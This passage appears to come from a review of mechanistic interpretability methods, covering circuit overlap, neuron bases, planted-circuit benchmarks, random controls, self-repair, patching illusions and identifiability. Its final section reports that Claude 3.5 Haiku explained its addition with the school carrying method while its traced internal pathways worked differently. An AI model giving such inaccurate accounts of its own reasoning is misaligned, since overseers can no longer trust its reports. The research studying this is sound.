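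The averages may also hide smaller groups. The formal domain has 190 possible pairs of tasks, and in 63 of them both tasks are arithmetic, both are logic or both involve code and algorithms. Several of these pairs are close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If the 63 pairs had an average overlap of 30%, the other 127 would only have to average 6.4% to give the reported average of 14.2%. That would still be twice the overlap with other domains, but it would suggest several loosely related systems more than a single one for formal reasoning. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. Leaving out the close variants would show how much of the grouping remains.

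### Are neurons the right units?

All of this assumes that single neurons are sensible units to study. Many researchers doubted this for years because neurons often respond to apparently unrelated things, but several results from 2026 have reopened the question.

Arora and colleagues traced part of the problem to earlier researchers measuring MLP outputs instead of neuron activations. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the output. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on new sentences, and ablating them almost eliminated the behaviour.

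This result may also help explain the low reuse that Li and Subramani found. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the neurons is about 24,000 per example. If a simple task depends mainly on a few hundred, most of the 24,000 have tiny effects and may vary by chance. That would lower average reuse even if the important neurons recurred every time. Reuse stayed low when the researchers kept only 1%, but that is still about 2,400 neurons. Weighting each neuron by its effect would give a fairer measure.

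In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata makes a much broader claim, estimating that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activations. He calls this claim a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one job. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but he now argues that researchers misread such early examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center also disputes its optimism.

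A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that many of them needed a larger share of their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token and the smallest needed 37.9%, though the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. By this standard, a circuit with 0.1% of the neurons leaves out most of what a model uses to process a token, even if it includes the neurons that most affect the answer.

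A neuron with one clear function can still serve several tasks or domains. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. A researcher using an ablation matrix could assign this neuron to computing, religion or the name task, depending on which prompts they included.

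## Checking the methods against known answers

A method for detecting specialisation can report specialised parts where a model has none, or miss them where they exist. Researchers cannot detect either error in a model whose organisation is unknown, so they need test cases with known answers. Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is little evidence of specialisation if the method also finds low overlap when the task stays the same. Good transfer between two circuits suggests a shared mechanism only if transfer fails when the mechanisms differ.

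### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for specialisation in a copying task, where there was little reason to expect it. Each prompt ends by repeating its first five words, and the model has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The copying rule is always the same, but the words come from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data. The researchers matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that mixed all four.

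They ran ACDC, the automated search that uses real patches, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band, but the smallest solved only 30% to 67%.

The structure of the circuits suggests specialisation. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by a statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models. The share of edges common to all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, as if larger models had developed separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

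Tests of function contradict this. The researchers took the edges common to all conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and tested the result on every band. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others:

transfer efficiency = gain on other conditions / gain on own condition = 73.3 / 75.6 = 97%

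The figure was 81% in the smallest model and above 92% in the rest. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits look different but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to reproduce the full circuit's performance. In Pythia-1.4B, they reached only 14% of its accuracy. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

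Repeated extractions from one band are an even cleaner test because only the particular words and their arrangement differ. In Pythia-1.4B, 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, and the average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.39. Yet circuits did about as well on one another's prompts as on their own. Two circuits can therefore have an overlap of 0.39 even when the task and word frequency are the same. Of the edges found in only one band, about 1% recurred in all three extractions.

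The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last word of a prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. When they did this at the best layer, the models above 70 million parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore store the answer in the same form for rare and common words. The result is weaker evidence about how they find the answer, because the best layers were mostly late, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, and two different computations could produce the same form.

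A looser test, used in many studies, would have hidden the problem. It keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. Under this test, the edges common to all conditions reached 51% to 99% accuracy, compared with 12% to 62% when the researchers kept only the selected edges. The looser test inflated accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

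The study gives good evidence against large differences between the bands and weaker evidence against small ones. An own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Every model showed a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to using corrupted activations, because the advantage disappeared when they set activations to zero. But zeroing left the circuits of the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little room for any advantage to appear. With average activations, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. The study also treated each edge as the same at every word position, so it could not detect bands using the same edge at different positions.

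A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement with nouns from different bands, in prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and only one model had a significant own-band advantage (1.9 points). Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

### A case with two real mechanisms

These results would be uninformative if the tests could never find a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers to follow two rules. Each prompt consists of a cue, six random tokens, and a query that repeats one of the six. Under the first cue, the model must copy the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the second, it must ignore the context and recall the query's partner from a fixed table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only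 in the cue can therefore have different answers.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different parts of the model by ablating either all the attention heads or all the MLP blocks in the last three layers. In one model, ablating the heads reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Ablating the MLP blocks reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models showed this double dissociation. The researchers excluded the seventh because its recall also used attention.

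They then ran the same search and comparisons as before, with criteria for detection that they had set in advance. All six models met them:

| | Rare and common words | Copying and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The copying and recall circuits have an overlap of 0.21. Circuit size alone would give about 0.14, so there is little sign of a special relationship between them. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

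The control shows that the tests can distinguish two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as clear a separation as a transformer allows. Specialisation in a pretrained model may be partial, with some shared steps, and the control does not show how separate two mechanisms must be for the tests to distinguish them. The excluded seventh model would have been a useful intermediate case.

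### Building a circuit into a model

The two-rule models have two known mechanisms, but nobody knows exactly which edges each one uses. To test whether a search finds the right edges, researchers have to build the circuit into the model themselves. One tool for this is Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. If the program counts the x's in a text and then reports whether the count is even, Tracr might assign the counting to an attention head and the even-or-odd check to an MLP block. The correct circuit is then known, but most of the model's weights are zero, which is very unlike a trained model.

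In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted circuits in more realistic models by training new transformers to follow Tracr's programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component and trained the network to meet three requirements. First, it had to give the right answers. Second, it had to respond to interventions as the program would. For example, if the network reads a text with three x's but the counting head's activation is replaced with the one from a text with four, the network should answer "even". Third, replacing the activation of any unassigned component should not change the answer.

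The third requirement was new and proved necessary. Without it, networks gave the right answers and passed the second test, but unassigned components still influenced the output. Adding it meant that replacing an unassigned component's activation had little effect, although setting such components to zero still had one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, though zeroing is also widely considered unreliable.

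The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than Tracr's do. In the example Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a network trained normally on the same task. Removing the components that ACDC rejected also had an effect on accuracy closer to that seen in the normally trained network. But these networks are very small, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model runs many computations at once. They also have unusually small gradients, which may put some search methods at a disadvantage.

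### How well the searches recover planted circuits

A common score for recovery is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC scored highest, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP scored poorly.

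In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark. They tried to plant 30 further circuits and kept the 8 that passed their check. They then trained a second neural network on models with known circuits and used it to predict the circuits of 16 other models. Its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a method fitted separately to each model.

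When few edges belong to the circuit, a method can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still select more wrong edges than correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edges are correct. An AUROC of 0.95 roughly allows a cut-off that keeps 45 of them along with 10% of the other 950, so the resulting circuit has 45 correct edges and 95 wrong ones.

Planted circuits may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records activations and uses regression to find which components predict which later ones. Without intervening, it recovered circuits on InterpBench about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG. This may work partly because of how InterpBench trains its models. According to Gupta and colleagues, the third requirement makes unassigned components constant across the task's inputs,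 so a component that varies probably belongs to the circuit. In a language model, many components vary with the prompt without affecting the answer.

A circuit can also behave like the model without being the planted circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits of the same size gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. In all ten InterpBench models they tested, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. In one, the planted circuit agreed 97.3% of the time and EAP-IG's circuits 99.8%. A circuit that outscores the planted one must differ from it, so a researcher who chose between them by behaviour alone would choose the wrong one.

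A circuit that scores as more faithful can even behave less like the model. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method, using KL divergence to measure faithfulness. On four tasks in pretrained models, including the name task, the more faithful circuit reproduced fewer of the model's answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. On InterpBench, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%. The average shortfall was small, at about 2 points or less, and some of these reversals may be chance because there were only 100 test prompts. But shortfalls were larger with zero ablation, reaching an average of 11.75 points for one method on the pretrained models.

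Geng and colleagues trace the reversals to replaced activations outside a circuit, which change the inputs to the parts inside it. Restoring some of the original activations corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases, although the search could try up to 50 combinations per case.

### Random controls and a second set of heads

When researchers ablate hundreds of heads, the model is likely to get worse whichever heads they choose. A size-matched random control measures this general damage by ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may be unusually harmless or harmful.

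Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, used such controls on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Mamba keeps a compressed memory of the text it has read, and gates set how strongly each token changes that memory. The second version, Mamba-2, groups its channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate. Many gates respond strongly to line breaks and to the marker that begins every text.

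The researchers selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, ablated them, and measured the rise in prediction error, in nats, on the next eight tokens. A rise of 1 nat means the right token's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7. In one test of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the error rose by 2.40 nats. Ablating a random set of the same number of heads raised it by 1.80 nats on average across 30 sets, so only 0.60 nats of the increase was specific to the selected heads.

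Even an effect well above the random control does not make a set unique. Jiang and Zhang selected a second set of heads by a different rule, taking those with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, only 13 of its 254 heads were also in the first set. Ablating the second set had at least as large an effect. The researchers then left out the shared heads and ablated the rest of each set. The table shows the rise in error in nats, after subtracting the random control:

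| Model and tokens predicted | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

A researcher who had tried only one selection rule could have mistaken its heads for the whole mechanism. The table does not show that the two sets are complete, interchangeable mechanisms, because the last row is the only one where both have a clear effect without the shared heads. In the third row, the second set's effect comes almost entirely from the 13 heads it shares with the first. Both sets could also be parts of one larger mechanism, since ablation tests only whether heads are necessary.

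The signal Jiang and Zhang used to choose the first set of heads was also a poor guide to how they work. Altering the input to the heads' gates changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

Random controls have a similar limit in transformers. The 75 copying circuits from Bayat Makou and colleagues, some of which shared few edges with one another, each beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. The random circuits were also fairly easy to beat, because their edges did not have to form a connected path from the prompt to the answer.

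A control set of units may need to match the target set in activation strength as well as size. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and tested whether Mamba-2 and the older Mamba-1 could retrieve it. Both succeeded in all 30 trials. Ablating the units that respond to the start marker made both models fail every trial, while ablating a random set of the same size caused no failures. The researchers then ablated an equal number of other units in each layer, choosing those with the strongest gate activations. Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact every time, but Mamba-1 never did. The random control alone would have made the start-marker units in Mamba-1 look special, even though ablating other highly active units did the same damage.

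## What an intervention can and cannot identify

A matched control can show that a patch had more effect than other patches of the same size, but not why. Suppose that replacing one attention head's output during the run on "The keys on the cabinet" makes the model answer "is". To conclude that this head is the mechanism for agreement, a researcher has to make three assumptions, each of which can fail: that no other part of the model carries the same information, that the patch did not switch on a pathway the model normally leaves unused, and that the change in logits reflects the behaviour in question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls these assumptions circuit completeness, pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency.

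### When other parts take over

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's contribution to the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers replace that output and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also disrupts any later layer that uses the output.

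Later layers compensated for the ablation. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another often contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so the compensation must have another cause.

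*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing the head's output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair. The amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect barely predicted how much the logit would fall when the head's output was replaced.

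Some self-repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor increases the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and every time when they set the output to zero.

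Self-repair also weakens evidence for specialisation. If ablating the agreement circuit leaves addition intact, the circuit may play no part in addition, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. A double dissociation therefore gives weaker evidence that a circuit does not contribute to the spared ability than that it does contribute to the impaired one.

### Waking a dormant pathway

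A patch can also succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. This is a particular risk when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. The network copies its input to units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. Its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, which always equals the input. Only unit 3 carries the signal, because unit 1 has no connection to the output and unit 2, which does, is always zero.

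Now suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2. This patch copies the sum of the two units from the run on 5 and keeps their difference from the run on 1. The sum has to be 5 and the difference 1, so unit 1 becomes 3 and unit 2 becomes 2:

| | Weight in the output | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1, patched |
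|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Output** | | **1** | **5** | **5** |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the researcher had patched unit 3, although unit 3 has not changed. The patch moved half of the difference in unit 1, where it had no effect, into unit 2, where it affected the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network carries its input along the patched direction.

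This mistake is easy to make in MLP blocks. A block in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name in the name task. DAS trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. In an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, DAS found a direction along which patching reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. Patching the whole block slightly increased the lead.

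A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the wrong name usually came out ahead. With the part that the name movers cannot read removed, it still reduced the lead by 127.5%. The MLP direction, by contrast, provides little evidence about what the block has learned, because the researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

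The same error can arise when researchers try to find where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while patching the whole block had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

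In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied Makelov and colleagues' check to unit 3 of the toy network. After they removed the part of the unit's direction that cannot affect the output, the patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, so unit 3 would fail the check even though it carries the signal.

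The patch gives 1.8 because Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, it gives 5 again, but so does the same test of the misleading direction. Either way, the check cannot distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this network. The evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes the results from the whole-block patch and the random weights.

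Wu and colleagues also argue that the toy network has no uniquely correct description. Copying a number x gives the same result as computing x − x + x, and the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal under a different choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but argue that in GPT-2 such a change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, which seem to do different kinds of work. An MLP block could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in every block between two communicating components. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking which components write to them and read from them.

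### A measure that moves without the behaviour

The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP direction had an effect worth explaining. Intervening on it reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% but changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. Wu and colleagues regard this result as a failure to find anything. In their example, the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. With only two possible answers, this halves the logit difference but doesn't change the model's answer.

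Makelov and colleagues defended the logit difference because it registers partial contributions that accuracy can miss. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they trained a direction on each attention head in one layer separately, none of these directions changed the answer, but a direction in the layer's combined attention output changed it about 48% of the time. But a claim that a patch controls behaviour requires evidence that the answer changes.

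### When several explanations fit

Even if a patch wakes no dormant pathway and the measure is sound, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which it does not. A model receives 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input. The model outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Three circuits then reproduce its behaviour perfectly when everything outside them is set to 0:

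| Circuit | Matches the model on both inputs | Correct if a researcher sets A to 1 on input 0 | Correct if a researcher sets B to 1 on input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary faithfulness test cannot distinguish between a circuit containing only A, one containing only B, and one containing both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which contains both parts, and leaves a tie between the other two. No general preference for simplicity can break that tie, because A and B are interchangeable. Changing A and B separately identifies the correct circuit, since only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which combinations of changes will distinguish the candidates.

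Philosophers call a result overdetermined when each of several causes would be enough to produce it. Underspecification is a different problem, which affects methods that only predict, such as probes. Many predictors can fit the same activations, and most of them may have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers can address underspecification by limiting which explanations count, but they need more varied interventions to deal with overdetermination.

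Ties also occur in networks that researchers did not design to have them. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained toy networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, whether they found a circuit and then interpreted it or chose an algorithm and then looked for parts that matched it. Many circuits remained even when they required circuits to be faithful and as small as possible. The study does not show how often this happens in language models, which are far too large to search exhaustively. But phantom specialisation, in which different-looking circuits for the copying task worked almost equally well, suggests that the problem is not limited to toy networks.

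### Matching a model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For the name task, the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first or second, and then output the other name. Researchers choose activations that they think store the result of the first step. They replace these with activations from a sentence in which the names have the opposite order, make the same change in the algorithm, and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

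In Wu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, a single direction in the residual stream scored about 70% for name position. A score of 100% would mean that the algorithm predicts the network's answer under every intervention they tried. This is a harder test than ordinary faithfulness. In the example with two copies, setting A to 1 on input 0 makes the circuit that contains only B fail this test.

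The comparison requires a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the algorithm. DAS allows only mappings in which each step corresponds to one or more directions in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without such a limit, causal abstraction can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

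Suppose that every prompt gives a different activation. A sufficiently complicated mapping could identify the prompt from its activation, as a lookup table would, and calculate the algorithm's first step itself. After an intervention, it could output whichever activation makes the network give the required answer. The score would be perfect, but the mapping would be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

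Restricting the mapping to straight directions prevents this, but it assumes that models store information that way. If they do not, a low score may mean only that the mapping was too simple. Wu and colleagues add that researchers should train the mapping on many examples and test it on new ones. They criticise the experiment on the Eiffel Tower and similar facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might match only a trivial algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer.

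Testing on new prompts guards against memorisation, but it does not rule out rival algorithms, because each score applies to only one hypothesis and an incompatible one might score just as well. Some researchers hold that a network implements one true algorithm, whether or not we can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but points out that these researchers still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals.

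### Explanations of random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions in its brain because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. The equivalent in AI is getting an explanation when an interpretability method is applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers have reported such results for probes, learned features, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

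*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure. The examples here are invented:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of 500 sentences gives a different agreement circuit |
| Misspecification | No small set of heads reproduces the model's agreement well |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits reproduce it equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read grammatical number, and the researcher reports that the model uses it |

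The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other versions re-randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each rules out a different alternative explanation. For example, re-randomising everything except the word vectors shows how much of a result comes from the words alone.

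When the researchers applied this test to BERT, an older Google model, the conclusions changed considerably. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing probes with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was there from the start.

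The published experiments all used probes, so they do not show how well circuits or patching results would fare. A random network is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows that training contributed something, but both circuits in the second-to-last example in the table could beat it easily.

### Stating assumptions and quantities

Lin and Liu examined whether ten well-known papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so to some extent.

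In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, neither found a dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal one. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' frequent disagreements. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders' kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When another coder repeated this part, agreement with the earlier results was only 0.08.

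Some of the judgements are also debatable. Lin and Liu's audit records no test that could have proved the name-task circuit wrong, but Wang and colleagues had searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose missing parts of the circuit, and reported finding some. The audit is therefore poor evidence of how common the problem is. But its recommendation does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption were false.

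In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate. For a patching experiment, this might be the average change in the logit difference between "are" and "is", over a given set of sentence pairs, when a head's output at "cabinet" is replaced with its output from the other sentence in the pair. That quantity is well defined and the experiment measures it, but patching alone does not establish that the head encodes grammatical number.

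Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they require. Observation is enough to support a claim about an association, but a claim about the effect of a change requires an intervention. A counterfactual claim, about what would have happened on one particular prompt, also requires stating what else stays the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had shown. The researchers attribute this to the field's lack of fixed meanings for verbs such as "encodes", not to unreliable results.

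Counterfactual claims are easier to test in language models than in brains, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with any change they like. They still have to decide what to hold fixed. In Rushing and Nanda's example, replacing a head's output lowers the logit by 0.5 if the later components are held fixed and by 0.2 if they can respond. Both numbers are correct, so researchers who report "the effect of the head" need to state which one they measured.

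## From circuits to claims about how a model thinks

A patching experiment can measure exactly how far the logits moved without showing whether the model "knows", "reasons" or "understands grammar". Suppose that ablating a circuit lowers accuracy by 40 points on "The keys on the cabinet" and similar prompts. The claim that the model understands subject-verb agreement implies several things that the ablation didn't test: that the model will also choose the right verb after invented nouns and in longer sentences, that it will recognise "The keys is lost" as a mistake, and that it isn't relying on a shortcut, such as remembering common phrases.

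Simple addition is a good case for examining this step because the right answers are undisputed and there are several known ways to reach them.

### Three explanations of a correct sum

A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 might use a lookup table, which stores an answer for every pair of numbers. For numbers below 100, the table needs 10,000 entries, and the model cannot answer a pair it hasn't stored. It might instead follow an algorithm, a single procedure that works for every pair, such as adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Or it might combine heuristics, partial rules that each narrow down the answer. If one rule puts the sum between 88 and 97 and another gives its last digit as 5, only 95 fits both.

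Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence that four models, including Llama 3 8B, use heuristics to do arithmetic. They plotted how strongly each important MLP neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of those results. About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama 3 8B were enough for high faithfulness, and 91% of them fitted at least one heuristic on the researchers' list.

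The researchers then set the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero. On sums to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on other sums. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This account explained errors less well. The researchers had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply, but the sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the sums it got right. In total, though, those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

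In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model worked along two pathways at once. One produced a rough total, "near 92". The other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the second feature a lookup table, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits. All three explanations therefore fit part of the result. A small lookup table supplies one heuristic, and the combination works for any pair of numbers as long as the rough total is close enough.

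The same feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for the feature's label, because the new digit was the one expected from the label, even in a context very different from the original sum.

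Claude's explanation did not match the traced pathways. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Yet the features behind its answer in that conversation were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The model's account is therefore poor evidence that it uses the school method.

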